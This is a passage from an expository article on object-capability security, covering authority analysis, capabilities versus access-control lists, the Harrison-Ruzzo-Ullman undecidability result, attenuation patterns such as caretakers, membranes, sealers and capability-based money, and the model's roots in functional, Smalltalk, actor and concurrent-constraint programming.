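| Contacts | Bob might get a reference | No effect | Bob might affect it through Dave |
| Erin | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The third column of the table also shows that a list of the objects Bob can affect omits how he can affect them. He can add text to Journal but cannot read or erase its contents, and that difference matters a great deal for security. In the thread that Nicol started, Miller complained that even specialists misstate the distinction by saying that authority is about reachability. The arrows show the most authority Bob could have, and the code along the way determines how much of it he has.

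Doing this by hand becomes impractical for larger programs. *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (Spiessens, 2007) presented SCOLLAR, a tool that checks whether the known behaviour of some objects is enough to guarantee a safety requirement. It also lists ways to restrict those objects' behaviour that would guarantee the requirement while still letting them work as intended.

Miller gave only informal definitions of permission and authority. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal ones for a small object-oriented language. *authority question*, a message to the same mailing list from a group writing its own formal definition, raised a difficult case. An object holds a reference to a file, and its only operation passes the file to whatever function the caller supplies. The object's own code never reads or writes the file. Under Miller's definitions,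 the object has authority over the file because every permission counts as authority. Under a definition based on the effects that the object's code can cause, it might not have that authority, depending on whether the definition includes the effects of the caller's function.

### Are capabilities just access lists stored by row?

Capabilities and access-control lists look equivalent in the access matrix, a table Butler Lampson introduced in 1971. In an example from Miller and colleagues with three users and three files, Alice can write to the file `/u/markm/foo` and Bob cannot. The rules for changing the table determine whether Bob could ever gain that right.

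Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, provide a notation for such rules. In one of their examples, the owner of a file can grant access to anyone. Applied to `foo`, with Alice as its owner, the rule is:

`if own in (Alice, foo) then enter write into (Bob, foo)`

Introduction, written in the same notation, has two conditions:

`if ref in (Alice, Bob) and ref in (Alice, foo) then enter ref into (Bob, foo)`

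The introduction rule depends on whether Alice has access to Bob, but the example table has no cell for this because its columns are all files. Two systems could therefore start from the same table and have different outcomes for Bob. Alice could give Bob access immediately under the owner's rule, but under the introduction rule Bob could never get it if nothing connected him to Alice.

Lampson included rules for changing the matrix, and Miller says that people who cite Lampson for the view that the schemes are equivalent misread him. But Lampson's description of capabilities did not require Alice to have access to Bob before sharing anything with Bob. Anyone who learned about capabilities from that description would think they spread more freely than they do in the object-capability model.

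Under access lists, a file's name gives no access by itself, and Miller and colleagues consider this difference unavoidable. Other differences they identify are only usual practice. Access-list systems rarely let running programs create new subjects, the units that receive rights, and they generally let anyone who can change one entry in a file's list change the whole list. The matrix requires neither practice, and Lampson suggested that individual processes could be subjects.

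In the 2015 exchange, Jerry Leichter objected that the paper defends capabilities with clever additions but never considers similar additions to access lists. He recalled that the VMS operating system combined a file's own list with lists for the process, the group and the whole system. Frantz replied that the paper added nothing to the object-capability model, which working systems had followed since the 1970s. Leichter's objection is reasonable where the two approaches differ only in practice, since a more elaborate access-list system could narrow the gap. But combining lists doesn't make a file's name grant the right to use the file.

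Peter Gutmann, replying in the same exchange about Miller and colleagues, argued more harshly that anyone can "demolish" myths with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. Whether capabilities work in practice is separate from whether the two schemes are equivalent. Lecture slides from Purdue University acknowledge that the schemes change state differently, but raise the question of how users of a capability system would share files. Under the introduction rule, something must already connect the two users, so the system's designers must provide that connection.

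### What the undecidability result shows

People sometimes cite a theorem by Harrison and colleagues as evidence that nobody can work out where access rights will spread. Their model of a protection system has a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands like the two above. A command checks that the table contains certain rights, then makes a fixed list of changes, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A starting table is unsafe for a given right if some sequence of commands would put that right in a cell that lacked it. Owners can usually give their rights away, which would make almost every table unsafe, so Harrison and colleagues recommend removing the subjects trusted not to give rights away before checking whether a table is safe.

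They proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system. The proof constructs a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell.
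3. One subject has an additional right to itself that stands for the machine's current state. This also marks the cell that the machine is reading.
4. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine moves beyond the last visited cell, a command creates another subject.

The right that stands for the machine's final state can enter the table only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so none can decide safety for every protection system. Harrison and colleagues add that even for one particular system, built to imitate a universal Turing machine, no algorithm can decide safety for all starting tables.

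Only some restrictions on the commands make the problem easier. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, another lecture, notes that safety remains undecidable for monotonic systems, whose commands never remove anything. If commands cannot create anything, an algorithm can decide safety but probably needs exponential time. Safety is also decidable if each command makes only a single change, though Harrison and colleagues thought such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected a proof about how hard that case is and an argument linking two versions of the safety question, both of which remain undecidable in general.

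Miller says people often misread the theorem as showing that such an analysis is never possible. Harrison and colleagues had tried to prevent this misreading by comparing protection systems to grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can still prove that a particular programming language's grammar is unambiguous. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security*, recounts that in the same year Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder presented a protection system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

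The topological bound TA is easy to compute from the four connectivity rules. An analyst starts at Bob and follows references in both directions until there are no new objects to find, as in the office example. Objects the program creates later don't complicate this, because each one starts in its creator's group.

The exact set EA is undecidable in general because it depends on what programs do. Alice's code might run a calculation and give Bob a reference to Journal only if the calculation finishes. To know whether Bob will get the reference, an analyst must know whether the calculation ever ends, which no algorithm can determine for every program. An analyst who can't tell has to assume it will end and count Journal among the things Bob might affect.

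## How can a program share less than full access?

The connectivity rules determine whether Bob gets a reference to Carol, but a reference has no built-in limits. A program that prints a document, for example, needs much less than full and permanent access to it.

Alice can give Bob part of her access to Carol by sending him a reference to an intermediate object whose code exposes only some of what Carol can do. Programmers call this attenuation. It needs no new language feature, because the intermediate object is an ordinary object and its code defines the access policy.

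### Facets

Suppose a building keeps count of the people inside. The entrance gate should only be able to raise the count, and the exit gate should only be able to lower it. This function, in simplified JavaScript, follows an example that Miller wrote in E:

```
function makeCounterPair() {
  let count = 0
  const entrance = { up()   { count = count + 1; return count } }
  const exit     = { down() { count = count - 1; return count } }
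  return [entrance, exit]
}
```

Each call creates one variable and two objects that share it. The objects are facets, meaning that they offer different operations on the same private state. Alice calls the function, gives `entrance` to Bob and gives `exit` to Carol:

| Caller | Message | Result | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | `entrance.up()` | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | `entrance.up()` | 2 | 2 |
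| Carol | `exit.down()` | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | `entrance.down()` | Error, no such operation | 1 |

Bob can't change `count` directly because it is a local variable of the function, and neither facet has an operation that returns the other. However, Bob can tell from the numbers he gets back whether Carol has been active, so the two can still signal to each other. Alice would have to make both operations return nothing to prevent that.

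Van Cutsem uses facets to finish repairing the shared message log. At first he gives Alice the function `write` and Bob the function `read`. If both modules later need to know the log's size, the programmer has to change every place that hands out these functions. Grouping the operations into a `writer` and a `reader` avoids this, because the programmer can add a new operation to either group.

Programmers can also put one attenuating object in front of another. If Alice wraps an already revocable file in an object that offers only `read`, and gives that object to Bob, his access is both read-only and revocable.

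### Redell's caretaker

A facet limits what Bob can do but not for how long. In 1974 David Redell described an intermediary that can be switched off, now known as a caretaker. In the code below, `on message` handles any message, whatever its name, and `send` forwards it:

```
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  let enabled = true
  const caretaker = {
    on message (name, args) {
      if (!enabled) throw "disabled"
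      return send(target, name, args)
    }
  }
  const gate = {
    enable()  { enabled = true },
    disable() { enabled = false }
  }
  return [caretaker, gate]
}
```

Alice uses it to let Bob print the document and then end his access:

1. Alice runs `[carol2, gate] = makeCaretaker(carol)`, followed by `bob.print(carol2)`.
2. Bob runs `carol2.getPage(1)`. Because `enabled` is true, the caretaker forwards the message to Carol and returns the text of the page.
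3. Alice runs `gate.disable()`.
4. Bob runs `carol2.getPage(2)` and gets an error.

Bob never had a direct reference to Carol, and he has no reference to the gate, so he can't switch the caretaker back on. If he passed `carol2` to a component called Ted, Ted lost access when Bob did. Alice could also have given Ted his own caretaker, which she could disable separately.

Van Cutsem's version revokes access by setting its own reference to the target to `null`, instead of using an `enabled` variable. The revocation is permanent, and the garbage collector can reclaim the target if nothing else refers to it.

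### Where the caretaker fails

The caretaker returns whatever Carol returns, including references. Suppose the document contains a picture, which is a separate object called Dave, and Carol has an operation that returns it:

1. Bob runs `dave = carol2.getPicture(1)`. The caretaker forwards the request, and Carol returns a reference to Dave.
2. Alice runs `gate.disable()`.
3. Bob runs `dave.erase()`, and it works, because he has a direct reference to Dave.

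It is worse if any of Carol's operations returns Carol herself, as methods in many libraries do to let programmers chain calls. Bob would then have permanent access to the whole document. A caretaker is therefore safe only if Alice can rely on Carol not to give out references that should be revocable.

A membrane removes this condition by wrapping every reference that crosses it:

```
function makeMembrane(target) {
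  let enabled = true
  function wrap(x) {
    if (isData(x)) return x
    return {
      on message (name, args) {
        if (!enabled) throw "disabled"
        const result = send(x, name, args.map(wrap))
        return wrap(result)
      }
    }
  }
  const gate = { disable() { enabled = false } }
  return [wrap(target), gate]
}
```

The function `wrap` creates a caretaker, and all the caretakers share a single `enabled` variable. When Bob asks for the picture, Carol's answer goes through `wrap`, so Bob receives a caretaker for Dave. After Alice disables the gate, `dave.erase()` fails along with everything else that Bob obtained through Carol.

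The expression `args.map(wrap)` wraps references going the other way, from Bob to Carol. Suppose Bob sends Carol a reference to Eve, one of his own objects, so that Carol can notify him of changes. If that reference were direct, Carol could run `eve.show(dave)` and give Eve an unwrapped reference to Dave. The membrane instead gives Carol a caretaker for Eve, which wraps Dave before forwarding the `show` message.

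Text and numbers cross unwrapped. Bob can remember a page he has read, and no later action by Alice will make him forget it.

A membrane can also go around a loader, so that every object the loaded code creates and passes out is behind the membrane, and one switch disconnects an entire plug-in. Van Cutsem lists Firefox, which uses membranes between websites and its own privileged code; Salesforce, which isolates interface components with them; and the design tool Figma, which used them for third-party plug-ins.

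### The dispute over revocation

Miller and colleagues argue that capability systems can take access back, and they call the opposite belief a widespread myth. As an example, they quote Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote in 2001 that "revocation is infeasible" when capabilities are unforgeable references.

The claim is true of references, because only Bob can remove a reference from his own state. After Alice disables the caretaker, Bob still holds `carol2` and has permission to use the caretaker, but he can no longer affect Carol through it, so he has lost his authority over the document.

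In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro attribute the supposed proofs of impossibility to analyses that consider only the arrangement of the access graph. Disabling a caretaker changes a variable but not the graph's arrows, so such an analysis cannot detect it.

Miller and colleagues add that the 2001 argument was based on a model of capabilities as keys, in which subjects hold keys, resources have locks, and nothing is both. A caretaker has to be both, because Bob uses it as a resource while it uses Carol. Revocation is impossible in that model, but the result doesn't apply to systems in which any object can both hold references and receive messages. In *Comparing capability systems*, a 2026 exchange with Miller, Alan Karp wrote more broadly that caretakers are an option for any capability system.

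Miller and colleagues report that the CAP-III system implemented Redell's scheme. To keep long chains of intermediaries from being slow, KeyKOS and another capability operating system, EROS, recorded where each chain ended, so that most uses skipped the intermediate steps.

One advantage of access lists is that an administrator can delete Bob's name from a file's list at any time, even if nobody planned for it. In a capability system, Alice can revoke Bob's access to Carol only if she originally gave him a caretaker instead of a direct reference. But revoking access through a caretaker also cuts off everyone to whom Bob passed it. If Bob had been able to add Ted to an access list, Ted's entry would remain after the administrator deleted Bob's.

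### Sealers and unsealers

Facets, caretakers and membranes all give Bob less access than Alice has. Some tasks need an object that only one of its holders can use. Programmers provide this with a sealer and an unsealer, which they create as a pair. The sealer puts an object into a box that has no operations. Anyone can hold the box or pass it on, but only the matching unsealer can take the object out.

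*Abstract Data Types in Object-Capability Systems*, by Noble, Drossopoulou and colleagues, compares the sealer to a public encryption key and the unsealer to the private one. Within a single program, though, the mechanism needs no cryptography. In Miller's 2010 slides, the sealer and unsealer share a private table. `seal` creates an empty object as the box and records its contents in the table, and `unseal` looks the box up there. A forged box is not in the table, so `unseal` finds nothing.

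This is a form of rights amplification, since only someone who has both the box and the unsealer can reach the contents.

### Electronic money

The standard example of sealing comes from Miller, Morningstar and Frantz (2000). *Capability-Based Financial Instruments* starts from the problem that every new kind of contract between parties who distrust one another seemed to need its own cryptographic protocol, and that these protocols are too hard and expensive to design. It shows how to build money out of ordinary objects. Miller later called money the "factorial" of secure coding, after the function that programming courses use as an exercise. The programming library Goblins still includes a version, and the Spritely Institute's documentation page for it, *Simple Mint*, calls it a classic example.

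A mint issues one currency, and a purse holds an amount of it. Payment is awkward to program because it has to change two balances, while encapsulation lets each purse change only its own. Liskov's CLU avoided this difficulty because code inside an abstract data type could reach the private data of every value of that type. In an object-capability language, letting other objects set a purse's balance would make payment possible, but it would also let anyone with a reference to a purse set its balance to any amount.

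Noble and colleagues give the classic solution, in which each purse has a private function, `decr`, that takes money out. The purse gives this function to anyone who asks, but only in a sealed box. In simplified form, with the important lines numbered:

```
   function makeMint() {
     const [sealer, unsealer] = makeBrandPair()
     function makePurse(balance) {
       function decr(amt) {
1        if (amt < 0 || amt > balance) return false
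2        balance = balance - amt
         return true
       }
       return {
3        getDecr() { return sealer.seal(decr) },
4        sprout()  { return makePurse(0) },
         deposit(amt, src) {
5          if (amt < 0) return false
           let take
6          try { take = unsealer.unseal(src.getDecr()) }
           catch { return false }
7          if (!take(amt)) return false
8          balance = balance + amt
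           return true
         }
       }
     }
     return makePurse
   }
```

Whoever holds `makePurse` can create money, so the mint's owner must guard it. Other people can create only empty purses, with `sprout`.

Suppose Alice has 100 units, Bob has 200, and Alice wants to buy something from Bob for 30. She shouldn't send Bob her own purse, because anyone with a reference to a purse can deposit its entire contents elsewhere. She makes a new one for the payment:

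| Step | Alice's purse | Payment purse | Bob's purse |
|---|---|---|---|
| `payment = alicePurse.sprout()` | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| `payment.deposit(30, alicePurse)` | 70 | 30 | 200 |
| Alice sends `payment` to Bob | 70 | 30 | 200 |
| `bobPurse.deposit(30, payment)` | 70 | 0 | 230 |

In the second row, line 6 gets the sealed box from Alice's purse and opens it. Line 7 calls the function inside, which reduces Alice's balance to 70, and line 8 adds 30 to the payment purse. The total is 300 throughout. Alice still has a reference to the payment purse and could take the money back before Bob collects it, so Bob should hand over the goods only after his own deposit returns `true`.

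Alice tries to deposit a negative amount. She creates another empty purse, `spare`, and runs `spare.deposit(-1000, alicePurse)`. Without checks, her balance would rise from 70 to 1,070 and the balance of `spare` would fall to −1,000, but she could throw that purse away. Line 5 stops this. If a programmer deleted line 5, the test `amt < 0` in line 1 would still catch it.

Alice runs `payment.deposit(80, alicePurse)` with only 70 in her purse. The test `amt > balance` in line 1 makes the withdrawal fail, and line 7 ends the deposit before line 8 can add anything.

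Mallory, a dishonest customer, writes a counterfeit purse whose `getDecr` returns a function that always returns `true`. When Bob tries to deposit 30 from it, line 6 fails, because the unsealer can open only boxes that this mint's sealer made. A purse from another mint fails at the same line. Mallory could make the counterfeit return a genuine box from one of his real purses. Bob's deposit would then succeed, but the 30 units would come out of the real purse, so Mallory would have paid.

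The order of the lines matters too. In Miller's slides, `deposit` calculates the new balance before it withdraws from the source. If someone deposits 30 from a purse holding 70 into the same purse, the program calculates a new balance of 100, reduces the current balance to 40, and then sets it to 100. That creates 30 units from nothing, whether the owner is cheating or has confused two variables. The version above withdraws first and then adds to the remaining balance, so the purse goes from 70 to 40 and back to 70.

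### The powerbox

With all these patterns, the programmer must know in advance what to share, but a text editor needs whichever file the user picks. CapDesk, an experimental desktop that Marc Stiegler built in E, handled this with a powerbox, a trusted component that prompts the user and gives the program what the user chooses.

1. The editor starts with references to its own window and to the powerbox, but none to the file system.
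2. The user clicks "Open", and the editor runs `file = powerbox.chooseFile()`.
3. The powerbox, which does have access to the user's files, displays the usual file dialogue.
4. The user selects `letter.txt`.
5. The powerbox returns a reference to that file, and the editor can now use it.

When the user chooses a file in a powerbox's dialogue, that choice gives the program access to the file. In an ordinary program, the same choice only determines which file the program opens, since it could already open any of the user's files. The powerbox requires no extra work from the user, who doesn't have to answer a separate question about permissions. The shell likewise gives `cat` access to the files the user has named by opening them. A powerbox can also limit the access it grants, for instance by giving a picture viewer a read-only facet of the file.

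The dialogue has to be outside the editor's control. If the editor could send clicks to the powerbox's window, it could choose files for itself. It would gain nothing by drawing a fake dialogue, because only the powerbox can supply the reference. Users can still choose badly, and an editor that also has a network connection can send the chosen file anywhere. The method works less well when a task involves many files. To search all their documents, users would have to select a whole folder, which would give the program access to everything in it.

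### The costs of attenuation

Every intermediary adds an object, and every message through it takes an extra step. A membrane also creates a new caretaker each time a reference crosses it. Miller notes that the short membrane in his dissertation has the right security properties but "is not yet practically efficient".

Intermediaries also don't always behave like the objects behind them. Van Cutsem's caretaker for the log lists `read` and `write` by hand, so if the log later gains a `size` operation, the caretaker will lack it. In languages that support it, a caretaker can avoid this problem by forwarding every message regardless of its name. Even then, the caretaker may not work everywhere the original object does. E lets programmers stamp certain objects and declare that a variable accepts only stamped ones. A caretaker for a stamped object has no stamp, so the variable rejects it.

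Membranes cause particular trouble for code that checks whether two references point to the same object. If Bob asks for the picture twice, the membrane above gives him two different caretakers for Dave, so the check reports two different pictures. If Bob sends Eve to Carol and Carol sends her back, Bob receives a caretaker around a caretaker and no longer recognises his own object. A more careful membrane keeps a table of its caretakers so that it can reuse them and remove them when an object returns to its own side, but this requires more memory and more complicated code.

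These problems combine when the shared object is money. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob spend from her purse for one day. If she gives him a caretaker for it, he can call `getDecr` during the day and keep the sealed box. After Alice revokes his access, he can write a fake purse that returns the saved box and deposit from it into his own. He keeps the use of the box after revocation, just as he kept his access to Dave. If Alice uses the membrane instead, it wraps the box, and line 6 rejects the wrapper because the unsealer doesn't recognise it. Bob then can't pay anyone outside the membrane, even on the day he is allowed to. Alice does better to limit the amount by putting what she is willing to lose into a new purse, giving Bob a reference to that, and withdrawing whatever is left in the evening.

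Finally, attenuation makes it harder to find out who can reach what. An access list shows in one place who has direct access to a file. To learn whether Bob can affect Carol through a caretaker, an auditor has to read the caretaker's code and know the current value of `enabled`.

Even someone who reads the code can miss a bug. Miller's 2010 slides contain two versions of the membrane, and neither can revoke anything. In the shorter one, `revoke` clears a variable called `target`, but the wrappers check `enabled`, which never changes. In the longer one, `revoke` sets `enabled` to false, but the wrappers never check it. An inspection that looked only at which objects hold which references would miss both bugs. Such mistakes are a good reason to want machine-checked proofs, which researchers have since produced for caretakers, membranes and sealers.

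## What does it owe to functional, object-oriented, actor and concurrent-constraint programming?

The counter pair, the caretaker and the mint all keep private state in the local variables of a function. Several programming languages had functions like these before anyone used them for access control. Miller considers the object-capability model to have been "in the air" by 1967 and well established by 1973. By then, one line of work on operating systems and another on programming languages had reached the model.

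### Two origins

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) describes an interface for computers shared by many people. Each computation runs within a "sphere of protection", which is defined by a list of capabilities (a C-list). Each entry in the list points to something, such as a segment of memory or an input device, and records what the computation may do with it. A program refers to an entry by its position in the list. It can't refer to anything that isn't on the list, and only the operating system can change the entries.

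A major reason for this design was debugging. A program under test probably has faults, so the debugging system should be able to run it without exposing the user's permanent files. The debugging system creates an inner sphere and uses the `grant` instruction to copy some of its own capabilities into that sphere. It cannot grant more access than it has, but it can grant less. For example, it can give permission to execute a segment without permission to read it.

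A computation can also call a procedure that runs with a different C-list. The instruction is `enter j, r, k`, and it closely resembles sending a message:

| Part of `enter j, r, k` | What it specifies | Part of `bob.print(carol)` |
|---|---|---|
| `j` | The capability for the procedure | `bob` |
| `r` | Which of the procedure's entry points to use | `print` |
| `k` | The capability to pass to it | `carol` |

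The operating system suspends the caller and starts a process with the procedure's C-list. It adds a copy of capability `k` and a capability for the suspended caller, which the procedure needs to return. This protects the procedure from its callers better than it protects them from the procedure, because the procedure can also use the second capability to change parts of the caller's saved state.

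James Morris found much the same protection in Gedanken, a language John Reynolds published in 1970. In Gedanken a procedure is a value that a program can store or pass to other procedures, and other code can do nothing with it except run it. Morris gives the example of a procedure that returns how many times it has been called. The variable holding the count exists only inside the expression that creates the procedure, so callers cannot read it directly or reset it.

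He also shows how to check this. An object created in one region of a program's text can leave that region only if code there passes it to an outside procedure, returns it to an outside caller, or stores it in a variable that outside code can reach. A programmer can therefore prove that the count is private by checking every call, return and assignment that might involve it and finding that none lets it out.

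The two origins were connected. Morris names Dennis among the people whose ideas he built on, and he compares one of his programs to a C-list. Miller points out an older connection through the Burroughs B5000 computer, which Dennis and Van Horn credited with inspiring part of the capability concept. Burroughs had designed it to run Algol 60, the language from which Gedanken descends.

### Closures

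Functional programming contributed the closure, which is a function together with the variables that it uses from the place where it was written. Here is one in simplified JavaScript:

```
function makeRecorder(journal) {
  return function (text) { journal.append(text) }
}
```

Of the two names the inner function uses, `text` gets its value from each call, and `journal` gets its value from the call to `makeRecorder` that created the function. The closure therefore holds one reference, to the journal. Whoever receives the closure can add text to the journal but cannot read it, erase it or obtain a reference to it.

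Rees (1996), in *A Security Kernel Based on the Lambda-Calculus*, bases a whole security system on the rule that a procedure can use only the objects it captured when it was created and those it receives as arguments. This protects both the procedure and its caller, because neither can reach the other's variables.

All this depends on lexical scope, the rule that the text around a function determines what its names mean. Lisp 1.5, an early functional language, normally used dynamic scope, in which a function looks up names it doesn't define among the variables of the code that called it. If Alice has a local variable `carol` and calls a function of Bob's that mentions `carol` without defining it, the function gets Alice's reference, although Alice never passed it. Rees compares the later switch to lexical scope with the switch from passing file names to passing the files themselves.

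Closures provide most of what an object needs. Miller gives this formula:

objects = lambda abstraction + message dispatch + local side effects

Lambda abstraction means defining functions inside other functions, and the name comes from the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's mathematical theory of functions. A counter with two operations uses all three ingredients:

```
function makeCounter() {
  let count = 0
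  return function (message) {
    if (message === "incr") { count = count + 1; return count }
    if (message === "read") return count
    throw "no such operation"
  }
}
```

The inner function is the lambda abstraction. The tests on `message` are the dispatch, which lets one function support several operations. The assignment to `count` is the local side effect, and without it the count would never change. Miller leaves out inheritance, which lets one kind of object reuse code from another, because he does not consider it fundamental.

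### What closures cannot prove

Closures hide values well but are bad at proving where a value came from. Morris lists three ways in which outside code can misuse a value that represents something, such as a pair of numbers representing an interval. The code might alter the value, look inside it, or pass off some other pair of numbers as an interval. Putting the numbers inside a closure prevents the first two.

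Morris proposed seals, which the mint uses, and trademarks as defenses against impersonation. Only a trademark's owner can put it on an object, but anyone can check it. Unlike a seal, a trademark doesn't hide the object.

Rees argues that a language of procedures needs some such addition. Suppose Alice wants to know whether a procedure that Bob has given her came from the bank:

1. Alice can do nothing with a procedure except call it, so her test has to be a call that only a genuine procedure would answer correctly.
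2. Bob has a genuine procedure and writes a counterfeit around it.
3. When Alice calls the counterfeit with her test, it calls the genuine procedure and returns the answer.
4. On any other call, the counterfeit does whatever Bob likes.

The argument covers tests that rely only on calling the procedure. If the language lets a program recognise an object it has handled before, the bank can keep a private table of everything it has issued, and Rees's report contains a program that does this. He still wanted seals in the kernel, because searching a table takes time and the table prevents every object in it from being freed after the rest of the program has finished with it. JavaScript has since dealt with the second problem by providing tables that allow their entries to be freed. Rees called the whole problem "authentication", but later said, on a web page with the same title as the report,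 that he thought he had used the term incorrectly.

### What Rees removed from Scheme

Scheme is a dialect of Lisp with lexical scope, so it is already close to an object-capability language. The remaining difficulty is the outermost scope. A closure can use any name defined there, and in standard Scheme those names include procedures that open files. Rees built a small kernel, W7, and a full Scheme system on top of it called Scheme 48. These are the main features that he withheld or replaced when several users share the system:

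| Feature of standard Scheme | Danger when users share it | Rees's change |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures that open a file by name | A faulty or hostile program can overwrite or read important files | Each user has separate versions, and shared code must receive the file itself |
| Printing without naming a destination | A program can display a fake system message | Each user has a separate version |
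| `load`, which runs code from a named file | It reads files, and it reads and changes the current set of definitions | It cannot be shared between users |
| Assignment to top-level variables | A shared procedure can keep a copy of its input | A "safe" dialect leaves assignment out |

The last row comes from an example in which Lisa wants to sort a list of credit card numbers with a procedure that Bart wrote. Lisa passes the procedure only the list, but a closure can store its arguments, so the procedure could save the list in a top-level variable before sorting it, and Bart could read the variable later. The safe dialect prevents this by banning assignment altogether, which also rules out many harmless programs.

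According to Miller's summary, W7 removes global namespaces from Scheme, along with operations that load code with authority the caller did not supply, and adds seals and trademarks.

Two features still troubled Rees. The first was that a Scheme procedure can capture the rest of its caller's work and run it more than once. If Alice calls Bob's procedure and then ships an order, Bob's procedure can make the shipment happen twice, unless Alice's code checks whether it has already passed that point. Rees left open whether every user should have this operation. The second was the system's debugger, which he called "egregiously insecure" because it could look inside any procedure. He said the easy remedy was to disable it.

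People used Scheme 48 both where they expected mistakes and where they expected attacks. Undergraduates at Cornell University, many of them beginners, programmed mobile robots that ran it, and its checks kept their programs from damaging the robots. Another version ran on a web server, where it executed programs from anyone on the internet but gave them fewer procedures to use. These cases show that one small kernel can serve both purposes, although neither tested it against determined attackers.

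### Smalltalk's messages and global variables

In Smalltalk, which Alan Kay and colleagues developed at Xerox in the 1970s, programs do everything by sending messages to objects. Numbers are objects too, so a program adds 2 and 3 by sending 2 a request to add 3. In a passage that Miller quotes, Kay compared the language to "thousands and thousands of computers all hooked together by a very fast network". This uniformity helps access control because a rule about messages covers every way ordinary code uses an object.

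Smalltalk also lets an object handle messages that its author did not foresee. When an object has no operation for a message, the system runs the object's `doesNotUnderstand:` operation with the message as an argument. A programmer can write a version that forwards the message elsewhere. A caretaker that works for any target needs a feature like this.

The language does not control where references come from. A dictionary named `Smalltalk` holds the system's global variables, and all code can use it. Alice can run

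`Smalltalk at: #Drop put: carol`

and Bob can then run

`Smalltalk at: #Drop`

to get a reference to Carol, although nothing connected Alice to Bob. Classes are global too, so any code can name the class that opens files. Further operations meant for debugging and similar tools get around encapsulation. `instVarAt:` reads another object's private variables by number, and `allInstances` returns every existing object of a class, so code that can name the class of documents can find every document in memory.

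Smalltalk's usual way of initialising objects is another, less obvious weakness. A program creates an object and then sends it a message containing its initial references. Miller notes that any client can send that message again and so reset an object that others are using. Programmers can make each object reject a second initialisation, but they have to remember to do so. Under the endowment rule, an object has its references from the start, so no such message exists.

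The catalogue *Awesome Object Capabilities and Capability-based Security* lists Newspeak, a descendant of Smalltalk that follows object-capability rules. Newspeak has no global namespace, and a program that creates a module passes in whatever the module needs from outside as an argument.

### Actors and the locality laws

Carl Hewitt and colleagues at MIT introduced the actor model in 1973. By Miller's account, it combined Gedanken's closures with Smalltalk's messages. An actor has a script (its code) and a list of acquaintances (the other actors it can send messages to). When a message arrives, the actor can send messages, create actors and change its list of acquaintances. Actors work in parallel, but each receives its messages one at a time.

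In *Laws for Communicating Parallel Processes*, Hewitt and Baker (1977) asked which parallel computations are physically possible. They offered their laws as claims about nature that evidence could refute, and access control was not their stated purpose. One law rules out a machine that takes a second for its first step and does each later step in half the time of the one before, because it could finish infinitely many steps in two seconds.

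The locality laws concern who can know about whom. The basic unit is an event, the arrival of one message at one actor. An event's participants are the actor that receives the message, that actor's acquaintances, the actors that the message mentions, and any actors created in response. An actor can learn of another only at its own creation or from a message, and it cannot mention an actor that it doesn't know. These laws match the four connectivity rules closely:

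| Connectivity rule | Corresponding law for actors |
|---|---|
| Initial conditions | A computation begins with a finite number of actors |
| Parenthood | A newly created actor is a participant in the event, so its creator can know it |
| Endowment | A new actor's first acquaintances must be participants in the event that created it |
| Introduction | A message can mention only actors that its sender knows, and its receiver can then know them |

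The actor model differs slightly from Miller's rules. Two actors created in the same event can have references to each other from the start, while Miller's rules describe the creation of one object at a time. *Actors and Continuous Functionals* (Hewitt and Baker, 1977) also requires finite numbers in several places. For example, it states as a law that an actor has only finitely many acquaintances at any moment. It also observes that an actor defined purely in the lambda calculus can never change its acquaintances, so it adds the cell, an actor whose contents other actors can replace. Cells supply the side effects in Miller's formula.

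Whether the actor model was about security from the beginning is open to dispute. Rees writes that actor languages arose with little explicit attention to security, although he finds some security implicit in the rule that code can send an actor messages but cannot inspect it. But *Protection and Synchronization in Actor Systems* (Hewitt, 1974) had already proposed a single method, called encasing, for both problems in its title. Miller's dissertation, subtitled *Towards a Unified Approach to Access Control and Concurrency Control*, returned to those two problems 32 years later. Rees's claim that the actor languages had no way to recognise a genuine object is better supported.

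Miller writes that most capability researchers had missed the locality laws because Hewitt and Baker presented them alongside a great deal of other theory. These researchers recognised the resemblance only afterwards and had not built on it.

The actor model's way of handling replies also suits least authority. A request can carry a reference to a new actor that only receives the answer, so the provider gets no other access to the client. Miller observes that programmers in Erlang, a language inspired by actors, usually put the client's own process identifier in the request instead. Each process had only one identifier, so the provider could then send the client any message at any later time. Since 2021, an Erlang process has been able to avoid this by giving a temporary alias as its reply address and then switching it off.

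### A store that only grows

Concurrent-constraint programming is the least familiar of the four traditions. It developed in the 1980s from attempts to run logic programs in parallel, and Vijay Saraswat gave it a general form, which his book *Concurrent Constraint Programming* (1993) presents. Processes communicate through a shared store of constraints, which are statements about variables, such as X > 3. There are two basic operations:

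- **Tell** adds a constraint to the store.
- **Ask** waits until the store implies a given constraint, and then lets the process continue.

Suppose the store contains X > 3. A process that asks whether X > 2 continues immediately. A process that asks whether X = 5 has to wait, and it continues if another process tells the store that X = 5. No operation removes a constraint, so the store will always imply everything it implies now. The answer a process receives therefore can't go out of date, unlike the 7 that two Java threads both read from a counter.

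Unlike the mutable global state that object-capability languages forbid, a shared store lets a process tell or ask only about variables it has. A process gets a variable by creating it, by starting out with it, or by finding it in a value it can already access. Two processes with no variables in common, directly or through others, cannot affect each other through the store.

The variables, called logic variables, begin without a value and can acquire only one. If Alice and Bob share the variable X, Alice can send Bob a single message by telling the store that X = hello, while Bob asks for the value of X. To send more than one message, Alice makes the value a stream, which is a list with an unfinished end. She tells the store that S = [hello | S1], where `hello` is the first item and S1, which has no value yet, is the rest of the list. Her next message goes into S1.

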